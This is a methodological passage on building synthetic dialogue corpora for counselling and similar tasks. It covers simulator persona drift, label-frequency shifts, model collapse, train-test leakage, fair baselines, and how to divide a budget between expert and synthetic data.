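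A simulator can also lose its role at the start of a conversation. One simulator in Zhou and colleagues' study introduced itself as a customer-service agent in its opening message, even though its developers had trained it on real users' messages. Builders can test for weak role-keeping before generating a corpus. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) has the assistant reply to a user's question by admitting uncertainty and asking the user for help, then counts how often the simulated user avoids supplying the answer. A second test has the assistant suggest something the user didn't ask for and counts refusals. A counselling version of the first test could have the counsellor say, "I'm not sure what to suggest. What would you tell someone in this situation?" A simulated client who responds with a tidy list of coping strategies is likely to drift later.

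### Reminding the model who it is

Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of reminder in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. Four models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. After every four turns, four model judges rated visible symptoms in the student's latest messages, using an 18-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so by the end the student showed few of the traits in the prompt.

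Only the student model received the reminders, and each one applied only to its next reply. The short version was an instruction to remember its persona, and the full version repeated the whole persona prompt. In a third version, a separate model compared the latest ratings with those from the first four turns and wrote two to four sentences about which behaviours to show more or less.

| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
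|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short, at fixed points | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short, when the score had drifted | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, at fixed points | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, when the score had drifted | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, when the score had drifted | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The effect of the generic reminders faded quickly. When they were sent at fixed points, the score fell by about five points over each four-turn stretch without a reminder and stayed roughly level over stretches with one. Waiting for drift before sending them gave no consistent advantage over a fixed schedule, so monitoring for drift is worthwhile mainly when it determines the content of the correction.

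The 87% may overstate the benefit of specific corrections, because the monitor wrote them from the same 18 items that produced the score. A model told to sound more distracted will score higher for distraction whether or not the conversation becomes more believable. Frequent reminders also don't guarantee a stable client. Gong and colleagues' client model received its full instructions before every message and still sometimes began responding like a counsellor.

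Counselling is meant to change the client in some ways, so a builder has to distinguish that change from drift. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) does this by clinical plausibility. A patient may move from not considering change to acting on it, but the aggression that goes with antisocial personality disorder shouldn't fade just because the conversation is long. It therefore makes sense to split the client's description into fixed facts and traits, which reminders can repeat, and a state that may change under a stated rule, such as Rodriguez-Juan and colleagues' resistance score.

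### Separate agents and training penalties

Giving each speaker a separate model prevents one model from writing everybody's lines, but it also makes echoing possible. *SPASM* keeps the two models but gives each the history from its own viewpoint, with its own past messages distinguished from its partner's, so that the client model is less likely to continue the counsellor's side. Shekkizhar and colleagues cut echoing to 9% by having agents give structured responses at selected points. A builder could try something similar by having the client model fill in a short form with its role and message, then storing only the message.

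Developers who can train the simulator can also penalise drift directly. Gul and colleagues scored each practice conversation as follows:

score = quality × (coverage + naturalness + ending)

Quality is scored 1 or 0, with 0 for any conversation in which the simulated user switches roles, copies the task description or repeats an earlier message word for word. Such a conversation gets no reward, however natural it sounds. The share of conversations passing this check rose from 75.9% before this training to 89.8% after it, slightly above the 87.9% for real conversations. Because the check combines all three faults, it does not show whether role-switching alone became less common.

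The ending term deals with conversations that don't stop. The simulator receives 0.2 for ending after it has conveyed everything in the task, loses 0.2 for ending too early, and gets nothing if it never ends. Training with this term raised the share of conversations with an explicit ending from 62.5% to 82.8%. Without it, the same training lowered the share to 32.6%, probably because the other terms did not reward ending the conversation.

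Prompting alone is a less reliable way to end a conversation. Gong and colleagues' paired models often continued too long despite explicit instructions about length. Among the general models Gul and colleagues prompted to play users, GPT-5.6 Sol ended 49.8% of its conversations and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended 21.8%. Without an outside stopping rule, such as SimPsyDial's list of farewells, each overlong chat can add a dozen turns of thanks and encouragement, which shift the label frequencies of the whole corpus.

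### When label frequencies move

In the Japanese cooking interviews, Matta and colleagues found that GPT-4's dialogues contained more labelled items than human ones of about the same length. Every type of detail, such as tools, times and temperatures, was more common, as were two kinds of action (mixing, and baking or frying). The researchers attribute this to GPT-4's tendency to fit a whole recipe into each short dialogue, while the human sessions are excerpts from longer interviews. Their prompt probably contributed, because it included an instruction to add details "such as the tools, techniques, time, temperature".

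The labelling model caused a separate shift. On the same human text, GPT-4 assigned fewer baking-or-frying and simmering labels than the human annotators did, and more labels for placing things. For baking and frying, the writer produced too many cases and GPT-4 labelled too few. These errors partly cancel out, so a dataset builder who compared only the final label counts could miss both.

Label frequencies also shift in synthetic counselling corpora. In ESConv, which contains real peer-support chats, the most common emotion labels for clients are neutral (16.9%) and gratitude (9.6%). In Gong and colleagues' pooled synthetic corpora they are self-doubt (14.0%), fear (10.2%) and anxiety (8.4%), and neutral isn't in the top five. Empathy is the label on 24.1% of counsellors' turns in the synthetic data and 13.3% in ESConv. Part of the difference comes from the prompts, several of which describe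 a person in crisis, while ESConv covers milder problems.

### Comparing a corpus with its seed data

The comparison is only fair if the same annotators, or the same model, label both sets. Otherwise a difference may come from the labeller, as with the frying labels. Suppose experts label client turns from the seed data and a sample of the synthetic dialogues, with these invented results:

| Label | Seed data | Synthetic dialogues | Weight |
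|---|---|---|---|
| Change talk | 25% | 40% | 0.63 |
| Sustain talk | 15% | 5% | 3.00 |
| Neutral | 60% | 55% | 1.09 |

Adding up the differences without their signs and halving the total gives a single distance:

(15 + 10 + 5) / 2 = 15 points

That means 15% of the synthetic turns would need a different label to match the seed data. The builder should also count labels per conversation, because proportions alone can hide an increase in density like the one in the Japanese corpus.

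A gap of 15 points could be chance if the seed data contains only a few dozen conversations, because turns from the same conversation tend to resemble one another. To check, the builder can split the seed conversations at random into two halves, measure the distance between them, and repeat this several hundred times. If the halves often differ by 15 points, the synthetic data may not have drifted.

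The weight in the last column is the seed share divided by the synthetic share. In training, each sustain talk turn would count three times as much as it otherwise would, which restores the seed proportions. The cost is some loss of information:

effective number of turns = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Here w is the weight of each turn. The weighting reduces 5,000 synthetic turns to an effective number of about 3,970, which is a modest loss. But it adds no new sustain talk, so the corpus still has only 250 such turns, and any fault they share now counts three times.

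Reweighting is therefore suitable when the turns under each label are good and only the proportions are wrong. Regenerating is better when a label is missing or very rare, or when its examples all sound alike. Regenerating is also the usual choice for training on whole conversations, because a builder can't remove surplus change talk from a dialogue without breaking it. The builder can instead generate more dialogues with resistant clients and drop some of the cooperative ones.

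A new prompt needs to be checked against every label, including those that were already right. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the instructions that made GPT-5-mini a worse simulated customer overall also widened the gap between the assistant's success rates with simulated and real customers, from 0.18 to 0.29 on their calibration measure.

The seed data's label frequencies aren't always the right target either. AnnoMI's ratio of good to poor sessions, for example, depends on which videos its builders could obtain. A builder may also want extra cases of suicide risk so that there are enough to train a classifier. This is reasonable if the dataset's documentation gives their original share, so that users can correct for the change.

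### What happens over repeated rounds

Model collapse is the loss of rare cases and of quality when models train repeatedly on model output. The simplest example uses a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve, instead of a language model. Suppose a program draws n numbers from the curve, fits a new curve to those numbers by maximum likelihood, then draws the next n numbers from the new curve. Maximum likelihood picks the curve under which the observed numbers are most probable. Its estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean:

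estimated variance = Σ (x − sample mean)² / n

The sample mean sits in the middle of whatever numbers came up, so on average they lie closer to it than to the true mean. The expected estimate is (1 − 1/n) times the variance of the curve that produced the numbers. After k rounds, the expected share of the original variance is:

(1 − 1/n)^k

With n = 20, each round keeps 95% of the variance on average, and ten rounds keep about 60%. With n = 1,000, ten rounds keep 99%. The average overstates what a typical run keeps, because a few runs stay wide by chance and pull it up. The median run with n = 20 keeps only a little over a third after ten rounds.

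The variance that the curve loses becomes error in its mean. Each round shifts the mean slightly, and after ten rounds with n = 20 it has typically moved by about 0.63 of the original standard deviation.

In a dialogue corpus, rare clients correspond to the edges of the curve. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes how, in a loop with no real data, the model eventually produces a single outcome. Each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. In the earlier example, the three openings for the warehouse worker's first message would have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of replacing the others. Once a sample omits the rarest opening, later rounds can't recover it.

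### The argument over how serious collapse is

Shumailov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in *Nature* in 2024. Ott (2025) recounts in *Context Collapse* that models trained over several generations on synthetic data first under-represent rare patterns while their average performance still looks stable. Later their output narrows and becomes less accurate. Shumailov and colleagues examined an extreme setting, in which each generation trains only on the output of the one before.

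Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that developers don't usually throw their real data away, and that collapse can be avoided if each round adds synthetic data to the existing data. In the normal distribution example, suppose the program keeps its first 20 real numbers, adds 20 synthetic ones per round, and always fits the curve to the whole pool. In round j, the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/(20j²), a drop of 5% in the first round, 1.25% in the second and 0.05% in the tenth. About 92% of the variance remains after ten rounds, and that figure barely changes however long the process continues. Ott also proved that, for this kind of model, collapse occurs unless the data grows fast enough or the old data stays in the pool.

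Xie and Hu's review describes a less encouraging result for mixing, known as "strong model collapse", in which even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and larger models amplify it. Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, count a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be after training on the same amount of real data. By that definition, a model can count as collapsed even if its error has stopped growing. For someone enlarging a small corpus, the relevant comparison is usually with a model trained on only the few real conversations available, which is an easier standard to meet.

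Wu and colleagues also studied groups of models that learn from one another's output. In their analysis, a model's error stays under control if all its sources trace back, directly or indirectly, to reliable data. One good source isn't enough, since in one of their examples a model that learns from both a stable source and a model trained only on its own output still collapses. Dataset builders should therefore check where everything in the corpus comes from, including borrowed synthetic datasets and text from crowdworkers, who may have used a model to write it.

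Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, tried to calculate how much human data is enough. They treat a model as a list of probabilities, one for each possible output, and derive a ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees stability. If training is accurate, their condition comes to roughly:

human examples per synthetic example ≥ 2 / (T × p²)

Here p is the share of the rarest outcome and T is the sampling temperature. If the rarest outcome makes up 2% of the data and T is 1, the condition requires 5,000 human examples for every synthetic one.

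No builder of a small corpus could supply that much human data, and few would need to, because the theorem gives a sufficient amount and much less may do. By the researchers' equation, a model that samples at temperature 1 and learns its data perfectly will return to the human distribution with any steady supply of human data, however small. The general finding that protecting rarer cases takes more human data still applies. Sampling at low temperatures makes drift worse because it favours common outputs in every round.

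### When enlarging a corpus becomes a loop

Most of this theory doesn't apply to a corpus enlarged only once. Chen and colleagues used only seed dialogues as examples in their prompts, so each new dialogue was based directly on an expert's work. A single round can still produce homogeneous dialogues, but the generator's errors are not fed back into it.

A loop begins when synthetic dialogues go back into the prompts. Matta and colleagues gave GPT-4 eight example sessions at a time, of which six were human and two came from its own earlier output. They did this to widen the range of topics. Their loop was a mild one. If a human session counts as step 0 and each synthetic session is one step beyond the average of its examples, the average distance d settles where:

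d = 1 + (2/8) × d

This gives d = 1.33, so the sessions stay close to human text however many the model writes. With four synthetic examples out of eight, the distance would settle at 2. With all eight synthetic, it would grow by one every round. The calculation assumes that every example has equal influence and leaves out the model's own habits, which enter at each step.

Matta and colleagues measured how much the wording of new sessions overlapped with that of existing ones and planned to reject any that scored 0.7 or more out of 1. None did, and after they removed the most similar sessions, the highest score was 0.52. The surplus of mixing and frying remained, because a filter for similar wording can't detect a shift in content. A builder who reuses synthetic examples therefore needs to compare label frequencies after every batch. Xie and Hu list other early signs, including fewer distinct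 word sequences, a growing share for the most common words, and worse results on rare cases. Because the generating model itself hasn't changed, a builder who has kept the seed data can discard the latest batch and start again from the human examples.

Expert checking can slow this process or speed it up, depending on what the experts do. Marchi and colleagues note that filtering synthetic data can delay collapse but depends heavily on the quality of the checker. Deletion is the riskiest form of checking. If a reviewer rejects every number more than two standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution because it looks odd, a single round removes fewer than 5% of the numbers but 23% of the variance. An expert who deletes unusual clients as unrealistic reduces the variety of a corpus in the same way.

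Correction works differently because it brings in information from outside the loop. An expert who relabels a turn as sustain talk stops the labelling model's mistake from reaching the next prompt, and an expert who rewrites a client's reply adds some human text. The edited dialogue is still only partly human, though, and shouldn't count as a seed dialogue. In the counterspeech project, experts who edited finished dialogues removed little of the model's repetition. A sensible rule is to let only expert-corrected dialogues back into the prompts, keep real or expert-written examples in the majority, and record how many synthetic steps separate each dialogue from a human one.

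## Mixing synthetic with expert data and testing whether it helps

Synthetic dialogues can be accurate, varied and free of drift and still fail to improve the model trained on them. To test whether they help, a builder trains the same model twice, once on the expert-annotated conversations alone and once on those plus the synthetic dialogues, then compares the two on held-out real conversations. Lu and colleagues ran this comparison with their insurance calls, but many projects skip part of it. Chen and colleagues never trained a model on their expert dialogues alone, Stolte and Fetzer tested their model on acted versions of scripts from their own generator, and Asthana and colleagues tested on real conversations but used classifiers trained on synthetic ones.

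### Split first, generate second

Suppose the warehouse worker's real session is one of 133 in a corpus. The builder has a model write five variants of every session, then sets aside a random fifth of the combined data for testing. Each variant has an 80% chance of landing in the training set, so the chance that at least one variant of the worker's session does is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. If his real session is in the test set, the training set almost certainly contains a near-copy of it with the right labels, so the model can score well on it through memorization.

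*Class-Dependent Hybrid Data Augmentation for Multiclass Migraine Classification under Severe Class Imbalance* (2026) describes a case of leakage in medical data. An earlier study had created synthetic records from the whole dataset before splitting it, which inflated its accuracy. Performance dropped substantially once the synthetic records came from the training portion only.

A safe procedure has five steps:

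1. Remove duplicates and divide the real conversations into a training, a validation and a test set.
2. Generate only from the training set. This rule also covers the worked examples in a labelling model's instructions.
3. Store with each synthetic dialogue the identity of every real conversation behind it.
4. Use the validation set, which also contains only real conversations, to decide how much synthetic data to add and how heavily to weight it.
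5. Use the test set once, at the end.

In step 1, conversations with the same person belong in the same set. *Efficient ASR Training with Conversations that Never Happened* (2026), which trains speech recognisers on synthetic conversations, keeps every speaker on one side of the split and tests only on real conversations. In counselling, the Dutch motivational interviewing corpus has 80 sessions from only 18 clients, so a random split by session would put most clients on both sides.

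Step 1 is difficult with a small corpus. AnnoMI has 23 poor sessions, so a 15% test set would contain three or four of them, and one lucky guess would change the score for that category by 25 points or more. Cross-validation helps by using every real conversation for testing. The builder divides the sessions into five groups, or folds, and trains five models, testing each on the fold left out of its training.

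Each of those models must also train without the synthetic dialogues generated from seed dialogues in its test fold, so the record in step 3 is needed to exclude them. If every prompt contains three seed dialogues picked at random, only about 0.8³, or 51%, of the synthetic dialogues have no seed in a given test fold and can be used to train that fold's model. Drawing all three seed dialogues from the same fold raises the usable share to 80%.

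### Near-copies that survive a clean split

A test can be too easy even when the data are split correctly. In *Leakage-Controlled Structure-Preserving Augmentation and Template-Aware Evaluation*, Nushra, Turzo and colleagues (2026) followed essentially the procedure above. Their data were 725 symptom lists, each labelled with one of 85 diseases. They split the real lists first, made synthetic ones only from the training portion by randomly dropping and occasionally adding symptoms, and kept each synthetic list on the same side of the split as the real list it came from.

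Even so, 91% of the test lists differed by at most one symptom from a real list in the training set. Copying the label of the closest training list gave the right disease 95.2% of the time, compared with 97.5% for the best trained model. The researchers then removed every training list that had the same disease as a test list and differed from it by at most one symptom. Copying then scored 86.8% and the best model 94.5%. The near-copies had therefore raised the scores, but removing them lowered the best model's score by only three points, and part of that drop may come from having about 100 fewer training lists.

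Dialogues vary more than symptom lists, but they can also be checked for overlap with the real validation and test data. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) compares every synthetic training document with every real validation and test document. A filter for overlapping words removed 0.3% to 0.8% of the synthetic documents as near-duplicates. None of the remaining synthetic documents had an embedding similarity above 0.88 to any test document.

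The same audit found that synthetic patents mentioned the names of their labels about twice as often as real ones, so a classifier might learn to look for the name. Classification did not improve most for the labels with the most extra mentions, so this shortcut probably didn't explain the gains. Counselling data carries the same risk, as the simulated client who named his own thinking error shows. A builder can check for it by searching for label names in both the real and synthetic text.

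### A fair baseline

Synthetic data can seem to help more than it does if the builder puts less work into the expert-only baseline. One of Nushra and colleagues' simplest classifiers scored 60.8% with its default settings and 97.2% after they added synthetic data, an apparent gain of 36 points. But adjusting the classifier's settings on the real data alone raised its score to 96.1%. With settings adjusted in both cases, synthetic data added 1.4 points, which could be chance.

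Three other classifiers, all based on decision trees, still gained 10 to 28 points after the same treatment. For one of them, the researchers also tried simpler remedies for rare diseases, such as duplicating real records or giving rare diseases more weight. Accuracy was 72% to 77% with these remedies and 96% with synthetic data. Anyone who wants synthetic dialogues mainly for rare labels should test the simpler remedies too, because duplicating the rare real turns takes almost no work.

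The choice of measure can also make a small change look large. *The Impact of Synthetic Data Augmentation on Discourse-Pragmatic Function Classification* (2026) reports that the average F1 across categories rose from 0.386 with real data to 0.499 with the best synthetic addition. The area under the curve, which measures how well a model ranks cases that have a label above those that don't, stayed flat. The synthetic examples shifted the model's threshold for assigning rare labels without improving this ranking. Lowering the threshold in the baseline might have raised F1 by a similar amount.

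Synthetic data also tends to help weak models more than strong ones. *Transition-Matrix Regularization for Next Dialogue Act Prediction in Counselling Conversations* (2026) tests models that predict what kind of move comes next in a counselling conversation. The enlarged training set was 81% synthetic. A simple network trained from scratch improved from an F1 of 0.097 to 0.234, while pretrained language models gained little or got worse, with the best of them falling from 0.292 to 0.281. The simple network's improved score was still below what every pretrained model in the table scored when trained on real data alone, so reporting only the simple network would have overstated the value of the synthetic data.

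### The AnnoMI enlargement

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing*, trained several classifiers to distinguish good motivational interviewing sessions from poor ones. The AnnoMI dataset was unbalanced, with 110 good sessions and 23 poor ones, so they used GPT-4 to enlarge it from 133 sessions to 598. The classifiers used features of each session such as word categories, punctuation and the number of reflections. The best reached 96.4% accuracy, and 97.0% after they reduced its features to 17.

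The researchers don't report how they divided the sessions between training and testing, or any score for the 133 real sessions alone. They mention using cross-validation to choose features and settings. If they split the enlarged set randomly, about 78% of the test sessions would be synthetic, because GPT-4 wrote 465 of the 598 sessions. Variants of the same session could also appear in both the training and test sets. A classifier that labeled every original session good would score 83% on those sessions.

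Balancing the classes may have made GPT-4's style help predict the label. If the 598 sessions were split evenly, GPT-4 would have written 276 of the 299 poor ones (92%) and 189 of the 299 good ones (63%). A classifier could then score better by treating signs of machine writing as signs of poor counselling.

There is some evidence of this. Apostrophes were the fourth most important feature and counted towards a poor rating, and GPT-4 used many more of them than human therapists when the researchers had it write replies. Definite and indefinite articles follow the same pattern. Commas also counted towards a poor rating, but GPT-4 used fewer of them than the therapists did. GPT-4 wrote those replies from a different prompt than the synthetic sessions, so its style in the sessions may have differed.

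The researchers then used the classifier to compare GPT-4 with human therapists. It rated 52.7% of the therapists' replies and 38.5% of GPT-4's as high quality. When they gave GPT-4 a new prompt based on the classifier's most important features, with advice such as not overusing apostrophes, its share rose to 46.8%. Part of that rise may have come from the prompt making GPT-4's style less recognizable.

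The researchers could have fixed this with little effort by testing only on real sessions from folds that GPT-4 never saw. They could also have had GPT-4 write good and poor sessions in the same proportion as the real ones, so that a session's source did not predict its quality, and then corrected the imbalance by giving the poor sessions more weight. Even so, a model may have seen AnnoMI's transcripts during its own training, because the dataset is public.

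### What a fixed budget buys: expert labels

Most builders can afford some expert data but not an unlimited amount, so the useful comparison keeps the budget constant. Matta and colleagues did this with their cooking interviews. They trained a fairly small Japanese language model to find the cooking actions and their details. The 379 test sessions and 269 validation sessions were all human. The examples in GPT-4's prompts came from the training portion.

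For each budget, they varied the share spent on fully human data in steps of 10% and spent the rest on a cheaper kind. In one series, the cheaper kind was human dialogue labelled by GPT-4, and the budgets ran from $800 to $12,800. Training on a mixture gave the best results for finding actions below $6,400 and for finding details below $3,200. For actions, the smaller the budget, the larger the best share of machine-labelled data. Above those limits, spending everything on human labels worked best, because GPT-4's mistakes did more harm than its extra examples did good.

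At $133 for a full interview, those limits correspond to about 48 and 24 human dialogues. These figures come from one task, and Matta and colleagues warn that the useful range can vary a great deal between tasks. But counselling and medical corpora often contain a few dozen expert dialogues, and at that size the cheaper data still helped.

In the other series, GPT-4 wrote the text as well as the labels, and budgets ran from $200 to $1,600. A mixture of human and synthetic data worked best at every budget. At $1,600, moving 10% of the money to synthetic data brought a large improvement. At the study's prices, this replaced 18 of 184 human sessions with about 800 synthetic ones. The researchers expected all-human data to be best again from about $6,400 but didn't test this.

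Fully synthetic data also compared well with human dialogues labelled by GPT-4. In finding actions, $200 of synthetic data (roughly 1,000 sessions) matched $1,600 of GPT-4-labelled human data (roughly 360 sessions). A synthetic session was therefore about a third as useful as a human one and cost less than a twentieth as much. The $200 excludes the cost of the human examples in the prompts. The examples for GPT-4's labelling alone came from three complete interviews, worth about $400.

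Matta and colleagues stopped at 4,293 synthetic sessions, which cost $840, because adding more no longer improved the model. The model trained on $200 of synthetic data already did the task about as well as GPT-4, which suggests that training on more of GPT-4's labels could add little.

### What a fixed budget buys: preferences

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test, but on data for the preference stage of assistant training. Each example consists of a request, two answers and a label for the better one. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, first to imitate the preferred answers and then to favour them over the rejected ones. The tasks were giving helpful replies and summarising Reddit posts.

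For the synthetic examples, a small open model wrote a short conversation with two candidate endings, and a larger one voted 32 times on which was better. Each helpfulness example cost 1.0 cents and each summary example 1.9 cents, nearly all of it for the voting. Human examples came from existing collections and were priced at $1.30 each, based on the reported cost of a crowdworker project. To score a trained model, another model, gpt-oss-20b, compared its answers to 2,048 test requests with the preferred answers in the human test set. The win rate is the share of the trained model's answers that gpt-oss-20b judged better.

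Synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars, then levelled off. One model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 0.876 to 0.794 when the synthetic data budget rose to $1,000. Human data barely helped at these budgets, since $1,000 buys only 769 examples. At $13,000, human data overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never did so on summaries.

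Training on a small amount of human data could make a model worse. One model won 41% of its summary comparisons before any training but only 20% after training on 230 human examples, and it needed about 6,000 to get back to 41%. On helpfulness, training on preferences inferred from Reddit votes left all three models worse than no training. Filtering the Reddit data by topic and score didn't close the gap with data that annotators had labelled under explicit guidelines.

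Banerjee and colleagues also tried mixtures and explain why a budget split gives a misleading picture of one. If a share α of the money goes to human data, the number of synthetic examples for each human one is:

synthetic per human = (1 − α)/α × (price of a human example / price of a synthetic one)

On helpfulness the price ratio is about 130. With 90% of the money on human data, the result is 0.1/0.9 × 130, or 14.4. A budget of $13,000 would buy 9,000 human examples and about 130,000 synthetic ones, so a mixture that sounds almost entirely human would be 94% synthetic. Matta and colleagues' prices, $8.70 for a human session and $0.20 for a synthetic one, give a ratio of about 44:

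| Share of the budget spent on human data | Synthetic per human example, at 130 to 1 | Synthetic per human example, at 44 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 130 | 44 |
| 90% | 14.4 | 4.9 |
| 95% | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 1.3 | 0.4 |

For this reason they tested only splits between 95/5 and 99/1, at a total of $13,000. Almost every mixture did worse on average than the better of the two sources alone. On summaries, for example, Llama 3.1 8B had a win rate of 0.52 to 0.56 with mixtures, against 0.59 with human data alone and 0.72 for the best synthetic result, which cost a small fraction as much. They advise practitioners to commit to one source, starting with synthetic data.

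### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears when the studies are compared at similar budgets. Matta and colleagues found that mixing helps when the budget covers only a little human data. Banerjee and colleagues tried mixing only at $13,000, and in Matta and colleagues' tests an all-human corpus was also best at about that budget. Nobody tested preference mixtures at $500 or $1,000, where they would have had the best chance of beating human data. Even there, they might have lost to synthetic data alone.

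The human data also differed in what it contributed. In the cooking corpus, the annotation guidelines define a correct label, and the test measured agreement with labels made under those guidelines, so more human data trains a model on the same standard the test uses. A crowdworker's preference between two chatbot answers is a much looser standard. When two members of Banerjee's team labelled the same 50 pairs of summaries, they agreed on 60% of them (kappa 0.21). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training assistants, describes the same pattern across the field, with synthetic data working better where models are more reliable than people, and people remaining essential for establishing the ground truth.

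The scoring may have favoured the synthetic side as well. Banerjee and colleagues checked gpt-oss-20b against the same two people, and it agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other. That is reassuring, but the check used only 50 comparisons per task, and both people had a stake in the result. Medical dialogues give more reason for caution. Li and colleagues had a model and human experts rate 50 real and 50 synthetic consultations. The model's average scores per criterion ranged from 8.8 to 9.2 for the real consultations and from 8.4 to 9.1 for the synthetic ones, while the experts' ranged from 9.7 to 10 and from 7.5 to 8.5. A judge that barely distinguishes real from synthetic text will also tend to miss what a model loses by training on synthetic text.

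| | Matta and colleagues | Banerjee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human data | Labels made under annotation guidelines | Preferences, mostly from crowds |
| What the model learns | To label a dialogue | To write an answer |
| Mixtures tried | 0% to 100% human by cost, at budgets from $200 to $12,800 | 95% to 99% human by cost, at $13,000 |
| Scoring | Match with human labels | A model's choice between two answers |
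| Best use of a small budget | A mixture | Synthetic data alone |

Enlarging an expert-annotated corpus to train a classifier is closer to the cooking study. Training a simulated counsellor to write replies is closer to the preference study, but neither study covers it. The human data would come from professionals, and a general model judge would be a poor measure of good counselling. In both studies, synthetic data gave quick gains and then stopped helping, and a large amount of good human data eventually gave better results on most tasks.

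### Testing on real therapy exchanges

Cabrera Lozoya, Hernández Lúa and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Empathy*, come closer to counselling and test on the right kind of data. They collected 579 real client-counsellor exchanges, 365 from an Australian youth service's web chat and 214 from a published collection of therapy transcripts. Three of the researchers, trained over nine sessions with feedback from a clinical psychologist, rated each counsellor reply as none, weak or strong on three kinds of empathy. Emotional reactions express warmth, interpretations show understanding of the client's feelings, and explorations probe for what the client hasn't yet expressed.

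All 579 exchanges went into the test set. The training data was 3,081 labelled exchanges between Reddit users in mental health forums. The researchers had also generated 10,464 synthetic dialogues with GPT-3 and a small open model, but they added at most 420 of them, in batches of 30:

| Kind of empathy | F1, Reddit data alone | F1, with 420 synthetic dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 0.48 | 0.53 |
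| Interpretation | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Emotional reaction | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The gains were probably uneven because the Reddit data had few weak examples of interpretation and exploration but many of emotional reaction. It contained only 178 weak interpretations and 104 weak explorations, compared with 899 weak emotional reactions. In the real therapy exchanges, about a third of the replies showed weak interpretation and about a third showed weak exploration. The researchers spread the synthetic dialogues equally over the three levels, which added about 140 weak examples of each kind.

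Balance can't be the whole explanation, though. In another experiment, the researchers replaced up to half of the Reddit exchanges with synthetic ones while keeping the original proportions, and F1 for interpretation still rose to 0.43. F1 for the other two kinds stayed about the same. The synthetic exchanges may resemble real therapy more than forum posts do.

The improvement slowed after about 90 added dialogues for exploration and 150 for interpretation. Exploration peaked at 0.57 with 360 dialogues and fell back to 0.53 with 420. This doesn't establish 360 as the best amount, because picking the highest of 15 test-set scores rewards luck. The amount should be chosen on a validation set. The study shows that synthetic dialogues can improve a model built on forum posts. It doesn't show what they would add to an expert corpus, because it included no model trained on expert-labelled therapy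 exchanges.

### Training against a simulated user

Some developers train an assistant by having it talk to a simulated user and rewarding the conversations that go well, instead of using a fixed dataset. What the assistant learns then depends on the quality of the simulator. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of the same small assistant, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a general model instructed to role-play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on the user messages in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations.

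They then recruited 283 people to work on a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two unnamed assistants side by side, for at least five turns. The table gives the people's choices in the last row and, above it, the average score out of 100 that model judges gave each assistant when it talked to a simulator:

| Who the assistant talked to in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained against the role-player | Trained against the fine-tuned simulator |
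|---|---|---|---|
| The role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| The fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| A second fine-tuned simulator, kept out of training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| People (wins against the untrained assistant) | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training against the role-player raised the assistant's score by 20 points when the same role-player was used for testing, but the improvement vanished when the assistant was tested with people. This resembles leakage, because the assistant was tested with the same predictable partner it had learned to please. The simulators based on real users exposed part of the weakness, so a builder who can't run a study with people should at least test on a simulator trained on different human data.

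Adding real opening messages and personas, such as an impatient user, to the role-playing recovered some of the loss. It produced better assistants on a benchmark drawn from real conversations, though still worse than those produced with the fine-tuned simulator. Role-playing with a larger model made no significant difference, while a larger fine-tuned simulator helped. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger general model writes more fluently but not more like a person.

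The differences were largest on open-ended tasks such as creative writing and disappeared in mathematics and coding, where whether an answer is right doesn't depend on who asked. Counselling and coaching are open-ended, so quality would probably suffer there too, but the study didn't cover them, and a 58% win rate is a modest advantage.

### Order and weight

A builder with both kinds of data can train on them together or one after the other. Matta and colleagues trained on all the synthetic data first and then on the human data, which helped as long as the human data cost less than about $3,200. For the first stage, $840 of fully synthetic data worked almost as well as $12,800 of human dialogues with machine labels, with a difference of less than 0.02 in F1. Training on the expert examples last makes sense because they can correct habits that the model picked up from the synthetic ones.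 Neither budget study compared the two schedules directly, so a builder with time for a few extra runs should try both.

When training on both together, the builder has to stop the larger set from drowning out the smaller one. Suppose there are 100 expert dialogues and 1,000 synthetic ones. Giving each expert dialogue a weight of 10 makes the two groups equally influential, at a price that the formula for the effective number of examples makes visible:

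| Weight of each expert dialogue | Expert share of the total weight | Effective number of dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1,100 |
| 5 | 33% | 643 |
| 10 | 50% | 364 |
| 50 | 83% | 143 |

At a weight of 50, the 1,000 synthetic dialogues add the equivalent of only 43 dialogues to the original 100. The figures in the last column are also too high, because they are calculated as if every synthetic dialogue were independent, and dialogues that resemble one another contribute less.

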